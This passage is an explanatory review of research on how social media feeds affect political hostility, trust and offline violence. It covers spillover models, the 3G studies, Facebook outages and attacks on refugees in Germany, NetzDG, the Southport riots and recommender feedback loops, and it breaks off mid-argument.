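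The experiments are therefore compatible if hostile posts affect feelings only slightly and X's algorithm only moderately changed how many of them people saw. Gauthier's results on policy suggest that the algorithm had more influence through the accounts and subjects it promoted than through their tone. No experiment has yet tested this directly by varying a feed's subjects and hostility separately and measuring both policy views and feelings.

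### Are 1.5 to 2 degrees a lot?

The change per person is small. The average thermometer gap in Stray's sample was about 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reduces it by less than 4 per cent.

The researchers make the effects look larger by comparing them with the long-run rise in American polarisation. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of that rise, and Piccardi and colleagues equate their warming effect with 3 years and their cooling effect with 3.6. But Stray and colleagues measured the change in the gap between the parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only the change in warmth towards the other party. Americans' ratings of the other party have fallen by slightly under half a degree a year since 1978, so on that measure Piccardi's 2.11 degrees equals more than four years of decline.

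Either comparison can mislead, because a change that appears after a week of altered feeds may not last as long as one that built up over years of elections. Stray's experiment is more reassuring on this point because its participants used the new feeds for months. However, it did not follow them after the feeds returned to normal, so it cannot show whether the effect would persist without the rankers.

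Other ways of reducing dislike have larger immediate effects. Stray and colleagues cite a review of such interventions that found an average shift of 5.4 degrees. Most of the interventions were single sessions, and the review raised doubts about whether their effects last and whether they could be delivered to a whole population. A platform can apply a ranker to every user every day, so a shift of 1.5 degrees is more useful than it sounds if the effect is real and lasts.

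The practical value also depends on whether feeling slightly warmer towards opponents affects other attitudes or behaviour. In Stray's experiment, general trust rose, but support for political violence and empathy for opponents stayed the same. On this evidence, changing a feed's ranking can reduce dislike a little, but nobody has shown that a reduction of this size changes how people behave towards their opponents.

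The benefit may also be smaller on X now than it was in 2024. 404 Media reported that Nikita Bier said X has since greatly reduced ragebait. If he is right, an extension like Piccardi's would have fewer hostile posts to move, and moving them would probably have less effect.

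## Can experiments on individuals show effects on a whole society?

The feed experiments changed what a few thousand volunteers saw, while millions of other users kept their usual feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a small effect in such an experiment does not rule out a large effect of the platform on society as a whole. A volunteer with a new feed still has friends who use the ordinary one, and lives in a political culture that social media may already have changed for everyone, including the control group.

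### Treating one person and treating everyone

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes a similar argument about teenagers' mental health. Felton defines the effect of a local intervention as the difference between a person's outcome if she alone quits social media and her outcome if nobody does. The effect of a global intervention is the difference between her outcome if everybody quits and her outcome if nobody does. Felton compares the local intervention to persuading one tenant in a badly ventilated building to stop smoking, when the neighbours' smoke still harms him.

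Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could still affect someone who has quit. Her friends may show her posts on their phones, or pass on their anxiety. They may socialise mainly online, which leaves her out. The newspapers she reads may print more of whatever spreads on social media. Political hostility could spread in the same ways, for example when a man who has never had an account hears his brother repeat an insult from X.

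Researchers sometimes recruit people who do not know each other, so that treated participants cannot influence the control group. Felton points out that this solves only part of the problem, because people outside the experiment still affect all the participants.

### A model of spillovers

A short formula shows how far apart the two effects can be. Let y be a person's hostility towards political opponents, in standard deviations (SD):

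y = a + t·d + b·(average y)

The variable d is 1 for someone who gets the treatment, such as an engagement-ranked feed, and 0 for everyone else, and t is the treatment's direct effect. The spillover, b, is how much a person's hostility rises when the average hostility in the society rises by 1. Everything else that makes people hostile goes into a.

If one person in a large country gets the treatment, the average barely moves, so that person's hostility changes by t and nobody else's changes noticeably. If everyone gets it, the average first rises by t. People respond to the higher average, which adds b·t, then respond to that increase, which adds b²·t, and so on. The total is:

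t + b·t + b²·t + … = t / (1 − b)

The table uses a direct effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the change in affective polarisation that the 2020 deactivation experiment estimated.

| b | Effect of treating one person (SD) | Effect of treating everyone (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

An experiment on individuals produces the same estimate in every row, and a larger experiment would too. Even if half the country got the treatment, both halves would still live in the same society and respond to the same average, so the difference between them would still be 0.03 SD.

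The value of b for political hostility is unknown, and when b is high, small changes in it greatly alter the result. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.015 SD to the collective effect, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.3 SD. The value of b could also be negative, if people who see politics turning nasty make more effort to be civil. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that negative feedback of this kind can dampen or even reverse an effect. In this model it can only dampen the effect, because t/(1 − b) always has the same sign as t when b is negative.

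The formula works only if b is below 1. At b = 1, each round of responses is as large as the one before and the total grows without limit, which real attitudes cannot do. A society where b is close to 1 would behave more like the network models with tipping points.

The formula also leaves out social media's effect on newspapers and other institutions. We can include it by adding a term that raises everyone's hostility by c when the whole population is on the platform. The collective effect becomes (t + c)/(1 − b). With t = 0, c = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the platform raises average hostility by 0.1 SD, yet an experiment on individuals correctly shows no effect of a person's own use.

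### How large are the spillovers?

The best-known measurement comes from a nationwide American experiment in which Facebook encouraged users to vote and showed them which friends said they had voted. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. The total is 5.7 times the direct effect, which would make b about 0.82 in the formula.

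That figure is less reliable than it looks because, according to *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), the original analysis of friends did not properly account for the message's direct effects. Facebook had shown the message to the large majority of users, so most of the friends had seen it too. Researchers changed the design and corrected the analysis in a second experiment, during the 2012 presidential election, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the findings as replicated. But voting is a single public act that friends can copy on the day, and contempt for the other party might spread more easily or hardly at all.

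In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate how much larger the effect on society is than the effect measured in the 2020 experiments. He allows for spillovers, the experiments' short duration and Facebook's earlier cuts to partisan material, and roughly guesses that the collective effect is 10 or 20 times the measured one. He puts the measured effect below 0.03 standard deviations (SD), so the collective effect would be at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, compared with a rise in American polarisation of 1.1 SD over 40 years. He says the experiments are consistent even with social media having caused the entire rise, though the collective effect would then have to be at least 37 times the measured one.

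Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise, partly because much of the growth in polarisation since 2014 was among people without internet access. Spillovers could explain some growth in this group, but in the formula non-users always gain t less hostility than users. If non-users' hostility grew as fast as users' or faster, something else was probably affecting them, such as cable television or talk radio, which he also mentions.

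Sceptics can also object that an unmeasured spillover is not evidence of harm. The argument about scale weakens the claim that small experimental effects prove social media harmless, but it is no reason to think that the true effect is large. The argument applies equally to benefits. If Facebook makes people in divided Bosnian towns slightly warmer towards other ethnic groups, a high b would multiply that effect too. A high b also multiplies error. If an experiment finds that t lies between −0.01 and 0.07 SD, and b is 0.9, the collective effect lies between −0.1 and 0.7 SD, a range that includes both a modest benefit and most of the American rise.

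Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to underestimate collective effects in general, but they give an example where experiments overestimated one. Community notes, which are fact-checks that users write for misleading posts, seemed to have a large effect in experiments. A model fitted to data from the 2020 American election predicted that notes would barely change how much misinformation people saw, because posts by influential accounts spread widely before a note appears and many never get one. Later observation of the platform confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much.

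### The arrival of mobile internet

Researchers can capture some spillovers without knowing b by comparing whole places. If a new technology reaches one region before another, the change in the first region includes the technology's effects on neighbours, friends and local institutions. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two regions. Suppose confidence in the government falls from 52 to 47 per cent in a region that gets mobile internet, and from 50 to 48 per cent in a region that does not. The researcher attributes the extra fall of 3 percentage points in the first region to mobile internet. This assumes that both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

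The largest study of this kind, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G networks were the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse freely and watch video on their phones. In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. Confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points as a result, from an average of 51 per cent, and the share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

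The regions that got 3G early may have differed in other ways, such as growing faster. Guriev and colleagues controlled for income, unemployment and democracy. They also found that confidence in government did not fall before 3G arrived. The older 2G networks, which carried texts but very little internet, did not lower approval, and 3G did not reduce confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves. Finally, the researchers used lightning, which causes power surges and makes networks more expensive to build and maintain. Regions with frequent lightning got 3G more slowly for reasons unrelated to politics, and a comparison based on those delays gave the same result.

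These checks make it likely that mobile internet caused the fall, but they don't show whether social media was responsible, because a phone with 3G also gives people news sites, video and search engines. The study also cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of internet access, since people got both at once.

It is also debatable whether the fall in confidence harmed society. 3G lowered approval of governments only where they did not censor the internet, and lowered it most where they controlled the traditional media. Real corruption scandals raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose. Many people seem to have learned something true about their governments. Confidence in a government is also different from trust among citizens, which is more central to social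 cohesion.

The European results are harder to explain by better information alone. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, where 3G coverage in the average region rose from 37 to 90 per cent of the population. This expansion lowered the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had simply learned that their government was performing badly, some of them should have turned to those parties too.

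Even a comparison of regions can miss part of the collective effect. If social media makes the tone of national newspapers angrier, that affects readers in every region in the same years, whether or not their region has 3G. The method subtracts any change that the regions share, so the estimate leaves this effect out.

### The arrival of single platforms

Some researchers try to separate the effects of social media from those of the rest of the internet by studying the spread of a single platform. Facebook reached American colleges one at a time, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it arrived. Campante and colleagues, introducing the volume that includes this work, report that mental health worsened, especially among students already susceptible to mental illness. Because a whole college joined at about the same time, the estimate includes students'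 effects on one another. It could be wrong if colleges with early access were changing in other ways. The study also covers Facebook when it was a student directory and message board, before it became a ranked feed used by the general public.

Another chapter, by Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, studies places that adopted Twitter sooner because people from there discovered it at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2007. Where this led to more Twitter use, Donald Trump won a smaller share of the vote in 2016 and 2020, but the vote for Republican congressional candidates did not change. The comparison could mislead if festival-goers came from places that were already moving away from a candidate like Trump. The unchanged congressional vote is evidence against a general shift towards the Democrats, but not against a dislike of Trump in particular.

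In Europe, Manacorda, Tabellini and Tesei found that faster mobile networks increased support for parties that put natives or majorities ahead of immigrants and minorities. Part of their analysis used the birthplaces of telecoms managers, since areas near them tended to get better coverage. Their surveys showed opinions moving in the same direction as votes. Support for these parties is closer to out-group hostility than confidence in government is, but the study again measures the effect of the mobile internet as a whole rather than social media alone.

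Together, these studies are good evidence that new communication technology changes politics. They do not show a uniform loss of cohesion, and the studies of Twitter and 3G found that the two technologies helped different kinds of candidate.

### Established democracies and other regimes

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest review of the evidence, covering 496 articles. Studies of autocracies and emerging democracies often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information. Studies of established democracies more often linked them to lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation.

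One of the reviewers, Stephan Lewandowsky, says in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media use causes higher polarisation and lower trust in mature democracies. The review supports this less firmly than his wording suggests, because it combines studies that identify causes with others that report only correlations. Those correlations could arise partly because people who already distrust politicians spend more time online.

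The contrast between regimes also does not fully match the 3G results, in which approval rose for the cleanest governments and fell most where the state controlled the press. Researchers may have looked for protest and participation under autocrats and for polarisation in America. *The role of (social) media in political polarization*, an earlier review of 94 articles, found that researchers concentrated heavily on Twitter and American samples and did not define or measure polarisation consistently. A count of studies can therefore reflect what researchers chose to examine as well as what social media does.

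The articles in the Lorenz-Spreen review date from 2001 to 2021, according to the Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy?*, so the review covers none of the recent feed experiments. One newer synthesis, *Political Cynicism in the Digital Era* (2026), is a meta-analysis of a single attitude. The 23-country experiment by Rathje and colleagues treats individuals, so it will estimate t in each country but not b.

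### Randomising whole communities

The most direct way to learn about effects on a whole society is to assign whole groups to a treatment at random. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) describes a suitable design from public health. The researchers offered advice on maternal and child health to every household in 22 villages and to none in another 22. In 66 further villages, they offered it to between 5 and 75 per cent of households, chosen at random.

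Varying the share of people treated in each village makes spillovers visible in those who get no treatment. The next table applies the formula to such a design, with t = 0.03 and b = 0.5. It shows changes, measured in standard deviations, relative to villages where nobody is treated.

| Share of village treated | Untreated people | Treated people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0075 | 0.0375 | 0.03 |
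| 50% | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | 0.03 |
| 100% | – | 0.06 | – |

The difference between treated and untreated people within each village is always t, as in an ordinary experiment. But if b were zero, untreated people would not change, however many of their neighbours got the treatment, so any change in them shows the spillover.

An Indonesian trial has applied part of this idea to social media. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) reports that researchers divided 1,502 users from 30 provincial capitals into three groups. They asked one group to stop using social media for a month, asked the second to stop together with everyone in their households, and let the third continue as usual. Mental health improved in both groups asked to stop. Felton describes the results as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects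 per person. Only about a third of the other household members complied. The trial did not measure hostility or trust, and its largest intervention covered single households, which are far smaller than a society.

Experiments on larger groups are possible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite one that treated whole Reddit communities to study who takes part in political discussion, and another that assigned Facebook advertisements with political information to Mexican municipalities. Social media companies have long tested new features on whole clusters of connected users, because they know that tests on scattered individuals give misleading results. But the academic experiments with Meta in 2020 randomised individuals.

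One obstacle is the number of people required. An experiment that randomises individuals needs about 35,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. An experiment that randomises whole communities needs more, because people in the same community resemble one another and each extra member adds less information. If communities have 100 members and 5 per cent of the variation in hostility lies between communities, it needs about 207,000 people in more than 2,000 communities. If the collective effect were twice as large, it would still need about 52,000 people.

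Influence also passes between communities. A village has fairly clear boundaries, but members of a Reddit community read other communities and watch the same television as everyone else. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) shows that a person's outcome can depend on the treatment of people far away in a network, even if everyone responds only to their immediate contacts, because influence passes from contact to contact. Suppose each round of responses in the formula reaches one step further from the person, and an experiment treats people together with their direct contacts only. The experiment then captures only the first two terms of the sum, t + b·t. That is 75 per cent of the collective effect if b = 0.5, but only 19 per cent if b = 0.9. Experiments on small communities would therefore miss a larger share of the effect where spillovers are stronger.

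## Does social media lead to violence and unrest offline?

The largest feed experiment found no change in support for political violence. But survey answers are a poor guide to attacks, because very few people in any sample of volunteers will ever commit one. Researchers who study attacks therefore compare the number of crimes in places where many people use a platform with the number in places where few do.

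A platform could contribute to violence in three ways. It could spread hatred of a group, which makes more people want to hurt its members or encourages those who already do. It could spread false reports, such as a rumour that a refugee committed a murder. It could also help people coordinate by finding one another and agreeing on a time and place. A ranking algorithm does not affect all three equally, so evidence that a platform contributed to violence does not by itself show that its algorithm did.

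### Attacks on refugees in Germany

The best-known study, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), examined 3,335 incidents aimed at refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017, when around a million refugees arrived. Two thirds were damage to refugees' homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

They used the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. The number of posts on the page each week that contained the German word for refugee was their measure of anti-refugee feeling online. The number of residents who had been active on the page, relative to population, was their measure of how far that feeling reached each of 4,466 municipalities. They then estimated β in this relationship:

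extra attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users per head) × (refugee posts that week)

The calculation adjusts for each municipality's usual level of attacks and each week's national level, so neither a municipality that is always violent nor news that raises tension equally everywhere affects β. A positive β means that in weeks when tension is high, attacks rise more in municipalities where more people use the page.

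Müller and Schwarz found clear evidence that, in weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where a larger share of people used the AfD's Facebook page. A heated week had about 123 more of these posts than a quiet one. If one municipality had 2.9 more AfD page users per 10,000 inhabitants than another, roughly the difference between the cities of Bochum and Hannover, its rise in attacks from a quiet week to a heated one was larger by 35 per cent of the average rate of attacks.

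The AfD's share of the vote did not predict the same pattern, so the Facebook measure seems to capture more than the number of far-right voters. Posts on the page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union were not significantly linked to attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks weakened in weeks when other news, such as Brexit or the European football championship, held people's attention.

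### The outage comparison

These patterns could still have another cause, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people lost access to Facebook. The figures below, for attacks per 1,000 municipalities, are invented to illustrate the logic.

| Week | Little Facebook use | Heavy Facebook use |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 3 |
| Heated | 4 | 8 |
| Heated, with an outage | 4 | 5 |

A heated week adds 2 attacks where few people use Facebook and 5 where many do. The extra 3 might be due to Facebook, or to something else about those places, such as a violent local gang that reacts to the same news on television. The gang would still be there during an outage, so if the extra 3 attacks disappear when people cannot reach Facebook, Facebook is the likelier cause. The outages also help rule out the reverse explanation, that attacks lead people to post about refugees. If that were so, an outage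 would reduce the posts but leave the attacks unchanged.

Müller and Schwarz found newspaper reports of eight major Facebook outages across Germany and identified 313 severe local internet outages, counting each municipality and week separately. There were about 40 per cent fewer attacks in weeks with a Facebook outage and about 70 per cent fewer during local internet outages. During both kinds of outage, the link between local Facebook use and attacks in heated weeks essentially disappeared.

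The local comparison rests on very few attacks. An average municipality had 0.007 attacks a week, so the 313 municipality-weeks with outages would normally contain about two attacks. Müller and Schwarz assigned 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times over, and 97 per cent of the results were weaker than the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still a real possibility. They report similar results with a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, which would normally contain about eight attacks.

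The estimated effect of the local outages is also implausibly large, at 5.5 times the link it is supposed to remove. This would mean that heavy Facebook use protected refugees during an outage. Müller and Schwarz explain that an outage cuts people off completely, whereas the original link only reflects differences between places with more and fewer users. That could account for some of the excess, but the estimate is probably also imprecise.

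The eight Facebook outages are stronger evidence, since eight average weeks would include about 240 attacks across the country. The rest of the internet also kept working, which makes it easier to isolate Facebook's effect. But eight weeks is a small sample, and the study counts the whole week as affected however long the outage lasted. If Facebook was down for only a few hours, a 40 per cent fall in that week's attacks would be surprising.

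Critics raised some of these problems when *The New York Times* reported on a 2018 draft. According to Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines*, the statistician Dean Eckles objected that Müller and Schwarz had tested the robustness of their correlations but not of their outage results. The 2019 version includes several such tests. Techdirt also criticised the measures of Facebook use, which Müller and Schwarz had to build without Facebook's internal data. They could find a home town for only 39,632 of the AfD page's 93,806 active users, or about nine per municipality. As a check, they used active users of the German Nutella page to represent Facebook users in general, and got similar results.

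Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) also objected that if Facebook makes people violent by slowly changing their view of the world, a brief outage should not stop them. The outage results therefore fit better with an immediate influence, such as a post that provokes somebody who already hates refugees, or a message that arranges a meeting. Müller and Schwarz similarly say that hostility has many deeper sources and that social media helps to spread it.

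In an interview quoted by Techdirt, the researchers estimated that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. Even if that is right, none of that violence can be attributed to the ranking algorithm, because an outage removes friends' posts, groups, event pages and private messages on Facebook as well as the ranked feed.

### Hate crime in Russia and the United States

Evidence from Russia also suggests that social media amplifies existing hostility. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, studied the spread of the social network VK through Russian cities, using differences between cities that they argue were close to random. Hate crime rose with VK use only in cities that were already strongly nationalist.

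Bursztyn and colleagues measured earlier nationalism by support for Rodina, a party that ran on a xenophobic platform in 2003, before VK existed. According to a summary by FREE Policy Briefs, 10 per cent more VK users led to 20 per cent more ethnic hate crimes in the cities where Rodina had the most support, but had no significant effect where it had the least. The 20 per cent figure would therefore greatly overstate the effect in a typical city. They also found no evidence that cities that would later have more VK users already had more hate crime. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because VK spread fastest in violent places.

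In the United States, Müller and Schwarz linked Twitter use to hate crimes against Muslims, particularly during Donald Trump's political rise. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that a one-standard-deviation rise in Twitter use was associated with 32 per cent more hate crimes. This shows that the calculations are sound, but places with more Twitter users may still have differed in other ways that could explain the association.

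### Germany's law on hateful posts

If hateful posts contribute to attacks, removing them should reduce attacks. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) provided a national test of this. From January 2018, the law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly after a complaint.

In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) first checked whether the law changed what people saw. Tweets about refugees from the previously most toxic users became 19 per cent less toxic, compared with those from other users. The fall was about 5 per cent among people who followed the AfD. Both figures come from tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so they reflect Twitter's removals as well as any change in what people wrote.

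The platforms covered by the law also gained 8.1 per cent more users, relative to other platforms and other countries. This seems to conflict with the browser experiment, in which people spent less time on Facebook after an extension hid toxic posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that toxic posts can hold the attention of people already on a platform while discouraging others from joining.

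They then compared attacks on refugees in municipalities with more and fewer AfD followers on Facebook. After the law, attacks fell by 1 per cent more for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers per head.

This comparison misses any fall shared by all municipalities, so the researchers also estimated a national effect. They compared Germany with a weighted average of 21 other countries that had tracked its hate-crime rate before the law. Germany had an estimated 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants each year than it would have had without the law, or about 250 fewer a year nationwide. This estimate assumes that, without the law, Germany's rate would have kept tracking the average after 2017, and it covers all hate crimes, not just attacks on refugees.

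The timing complicates both estimates. Attacks on refugees had peaked in early 2016 and were already much less frequent when the fines began. They might have fallen faster in places with many AfD followers even without the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that places with many and few AfD followers had followed similar trends until then, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge in an earlier draft that nobody can test whether the trends would have stayed similar without the law.

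The researchers believe the law worked partly by making it harder to organise attacks. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and a long-running German survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Bursztyn and colleagues also found stronger effects in Russia for crimes with several perpetrators, and drew the same conclusion.

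However, group attacks would also fall faster if the law left fewer people willing to attack. If the number of willing people fell by 1 per cent, lone attacks would also fall by 1 per cent, but the number of possible pairs of attackers would fall by about 2 per cent. That is the same ratio as in the study, even if people could organise as easily as before. The survey is only weak evidence against this explanation, because potential attackers are too rare for a national survey to track.

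The evidence from German demonstrations is also inconclusive. Coordination should matter a great deal for violence at a demonstration, yet Müller and Schwarz found no significant link between Facebook use and such incidents in their first study. The study may have had too few cases to detect a link, since there were only 339 incidents and the estimated effect, relative to their frequency, was about as strong as for attacks in general.

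In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) conclude that NetzDG disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence. The evidence supports a modest effect of this kind. But the law made companies delete posts and did not regulate the order of those that remained, so its effect cannot show how much violence a change in ranking would prevent.

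### The riots after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls and injured ten other people in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". He was born in Britain. The police could not legally name him at first because he was under 18, but the next day they said the name circulating online was wrong.

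By then the rumour had spread widely. According to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of an inquiry into the riots by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million views on X between 29 July and 9 August. The invented name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches.

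Violence broke out in Southport and spread to towns across England and Northern Ireland. Amnesty International's *Technical explainer on X's recommender system and the 2024 racist riots* (2025) describes how crowds attacked a mosque in Southport, set up "checkpoints" on roads and tried to burn down buildings housing asylum seekers. On 5 August, while the riots were still spreading, Elon Musk wrote on X that "civil war is inevitable".

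All three roles are visible in these events. Prominent accounts spread hatred of Muslims and migrants. Other accounts, some with over 100,000 followers, spread the false report about the killer. People also used social media to organise, and the committee heard that they coordinated and incited violence in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp.

The committee said it had received "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including amplification by recommendation algorithms, "played a key part" in driving the violence. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said more cautiously that posts appeared to have contributed to it. Some witnesses warned the committee against putting all the blame on social media. One argued that X, like a carrier pigeon, should not be blamed for the messages it carries.

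Amnesty International's *X's design and policy choices created fertile ground for inflammatory, racist narratives* (2025) argues that X's algorithm chooses which messages reach the most people. It draws on Amnesty's analysis of the code that X published in March 2023. The ranking model favoured posts likely to start a conversation, whether or not that conversation was hostile, and gave replies far more weight than likes. Amnesty found no mechanism for assessing a post's potential for harm until enough users had reported it. The system also promoted posts by paying subscribers. X did not reply when Amnesty sent it the findings.

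Amnesty's analysis shows that the published system could have favoured a false and inflammatory claim about the murders. It does not establish how much the live system did so, because X had released the code 16 months before the riots and Amnesty did not compare what users saw with what they would have seen in a chronological feed.

### How much of this was due to the algorithm?

View counts do not measure the algorithm's contribution either. They include people who followed the accounts that spread the rumour and would have seen it in any feed. They can also count one person many times. According to Amnesty, posts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the murders, several times the population of the United Kingdom.

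Other figures are even less informative. The committee cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the invented name, but this is only the combined follower count of the accounts and pages that mentioned it. According to the same source, people actually saw the name 420,000 times.

Measuring the algorithm's share of the 155 million views would require knowing how many there would have been without ranking. An audit of X a few months later found that ranking amplified toxic posts by 39.2 per cent. If it had amplified the claims about the attacker by the same proportion, ranking would account for 28 per cent of the views (0.392 ÷ 1.392), or about 44 million. The true share could easily be larger, because a sensational claim during breaking news may attract far more replies than an ordinary insult, or smaller, because many people were searching for news about the murders.

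Even with an accurate count of views, researchers would not know how many people rioted because of what they saw. They could compare otherwise similar towns, as Müller and Schwarz did with Facebook, to check whether riots were more likely where more people used X. Neither Amnesty nor the committee did this. The committee also called for more research into how far recommendation algorithms spread harm, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence of its main conclusion.

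Other causes also mattered. A separate parliamentary committee found that the lack of official information had allowed misinformation to grow. Amnesty points to years of racism in Britain as well as to X. As in Russia, social media may have had the most effect where hostility already existed.

Amnesty sees a similar pattern in Myanmar, where it has investigated Meta's role in the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The army carried out much of the violence in 2017 and could coordinate its soldiers through its own chain of command, so Facebook more likely contributed by spreading hatred and false reports that made the violence more acceptable to the public. That could be a grave harm, but it is hard to measure because we can't observe what would have happened in Myanmar without Facebook.

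### Protest against governments

Social media helps people organise peaceful protests as well as riots. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that it led more people in Russia to join protests against the government by making it easier to coordinate. Enikolopov and Petrova also worked on the study of Russian hate crime, which found that social media helped people who attacked minorities.

An attack on a minority weakens social cohesion by destroying trust between citizens, but a protest against a corrupt government can require a great deal of trust, since each person takes a risk in the hope that others will come too. Where mobile internet has made people more aware of real corruption, unrest may show that they can act together on what they have learned.

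A count of "unrest" that combines riots with peaceful protests cannot show whether social media harms a society. Restrictions on coordination have the same problem, because a government that can shut down a platform to stop a racist mob can use the same shutdown to stop its critics.

### Which of the three roles does ranking affect?

Judging by the audits of Twitter and X, ranking has its clearest influence on the spread of hatred. In a tense week, a ranked feed could show hateful posts to people who don't follow the accounts that posted them. The studies of hate crime suggest that such posts matter most to people who are already hostile. However, none of those studies varied the ranking, so the link between a ranked feed and an attack remains an inference from combining them with the audits.

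Ranking can also make a false report spread faster, especially in the hours before anyone has corrected it. But it can slow the spread too, as Facebook's algorithm seems to have done with content from untrustworthy sources in 2020. Meta told the committee that during the riots it made posts less visible once fact-checkers had marked them as misleading.

The committee wants platforms to routinely lower the ranking of fact-checked misinformation, with stricter measures in a crisis. This would do little on the first day of a crisis like Southport's, when the police had not yet said that the name was false. Limiting how fast any unconfirmed accusation could spread would work sooner, but would also slow true reports. X's community notes had little reach during the riots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts and found notes on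 only 0.1 per cent of them.

Coordination depends much less on ranking. Members of a closed Telegram or WhatsApp group see one another's messages without an algorithm having to predict whether they will reply. Recommendations can still help people find the group or make a planned gathering more visible. But once people have found one another, a change to the feed on X or Facebook will not stop them from agreeing where to meet.

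## Could more capable AI recommendation widen divisions?

None of the feed experiments compared an older recommendation system with a more capable one, so they cannot show whether better prediction divides people. The argument that it could do so is based on mathematical models, simulations, one experiment with human readers and a few tests of language models as rankers. Most of this work starts from a feedback loop, in which a system learns a person's tastes and also helps to form them.

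### The loop in its simplest form

The loop has four steps:

1. The system estimates a person's tastes from what she has clicked, watched or answered.
2. It shows her posts that match the estimate.
3. She responds to some of them, and her opinions may change a little as she reads.
4. The system updates its estimate from her responses and chooses the next posts.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, reduce the loop to one line of arithmetic. A person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and so is the stance of each post:

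new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × stance of the post

The number α determines how strongly each post influences the reader. The system shows posts with a stance of 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and posts with a stance of 0 to everyone else. Suppose α is 0.1 and two people start at 0.52 and 0.48, almost in agreement. After ten posts they are at about 0.83 and 0.17, and after thirty at 0.98 and 0.02. Neither person wanted extreme posts, but their opinions became extreme because the system treated a slight leaning as a full preference.

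De Pasquale and colleagues then add diversity by making some recommendations random. Opinions now fluctuate short of 0 and 1 instead of settling there, and the distance depends on the share of random posts. In their illustration the share is a fifth, so the average post shown to someone above the midpoint has a stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Most opinions would therefore hover near 0.9 or 0.1, which is still a deeply divided population. To bring the average stance down to 0.6, four fifths of the posts would have to be random. In their simulation of 100 people, diversity lowered engagement as well as polarisation.

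The model assumes that people engage only with posts they agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also respond to posts they find offensive or enraging. Angry replies undermine the model's account of both what the system shows people and how their opinions change. Suppose a woman at 0.6 rarely answers posts she likes but often argues with posts at 0. A system that seeks replies will show her the posts at 0, and under the update rule they will pull her opinion down towards them. Once she falls below 0.5, her opponents are at the other end, so the system switches to posts at 1, which pull her back up. She ends up near the middle, so the model predicts that provocative feeds make people moderate.

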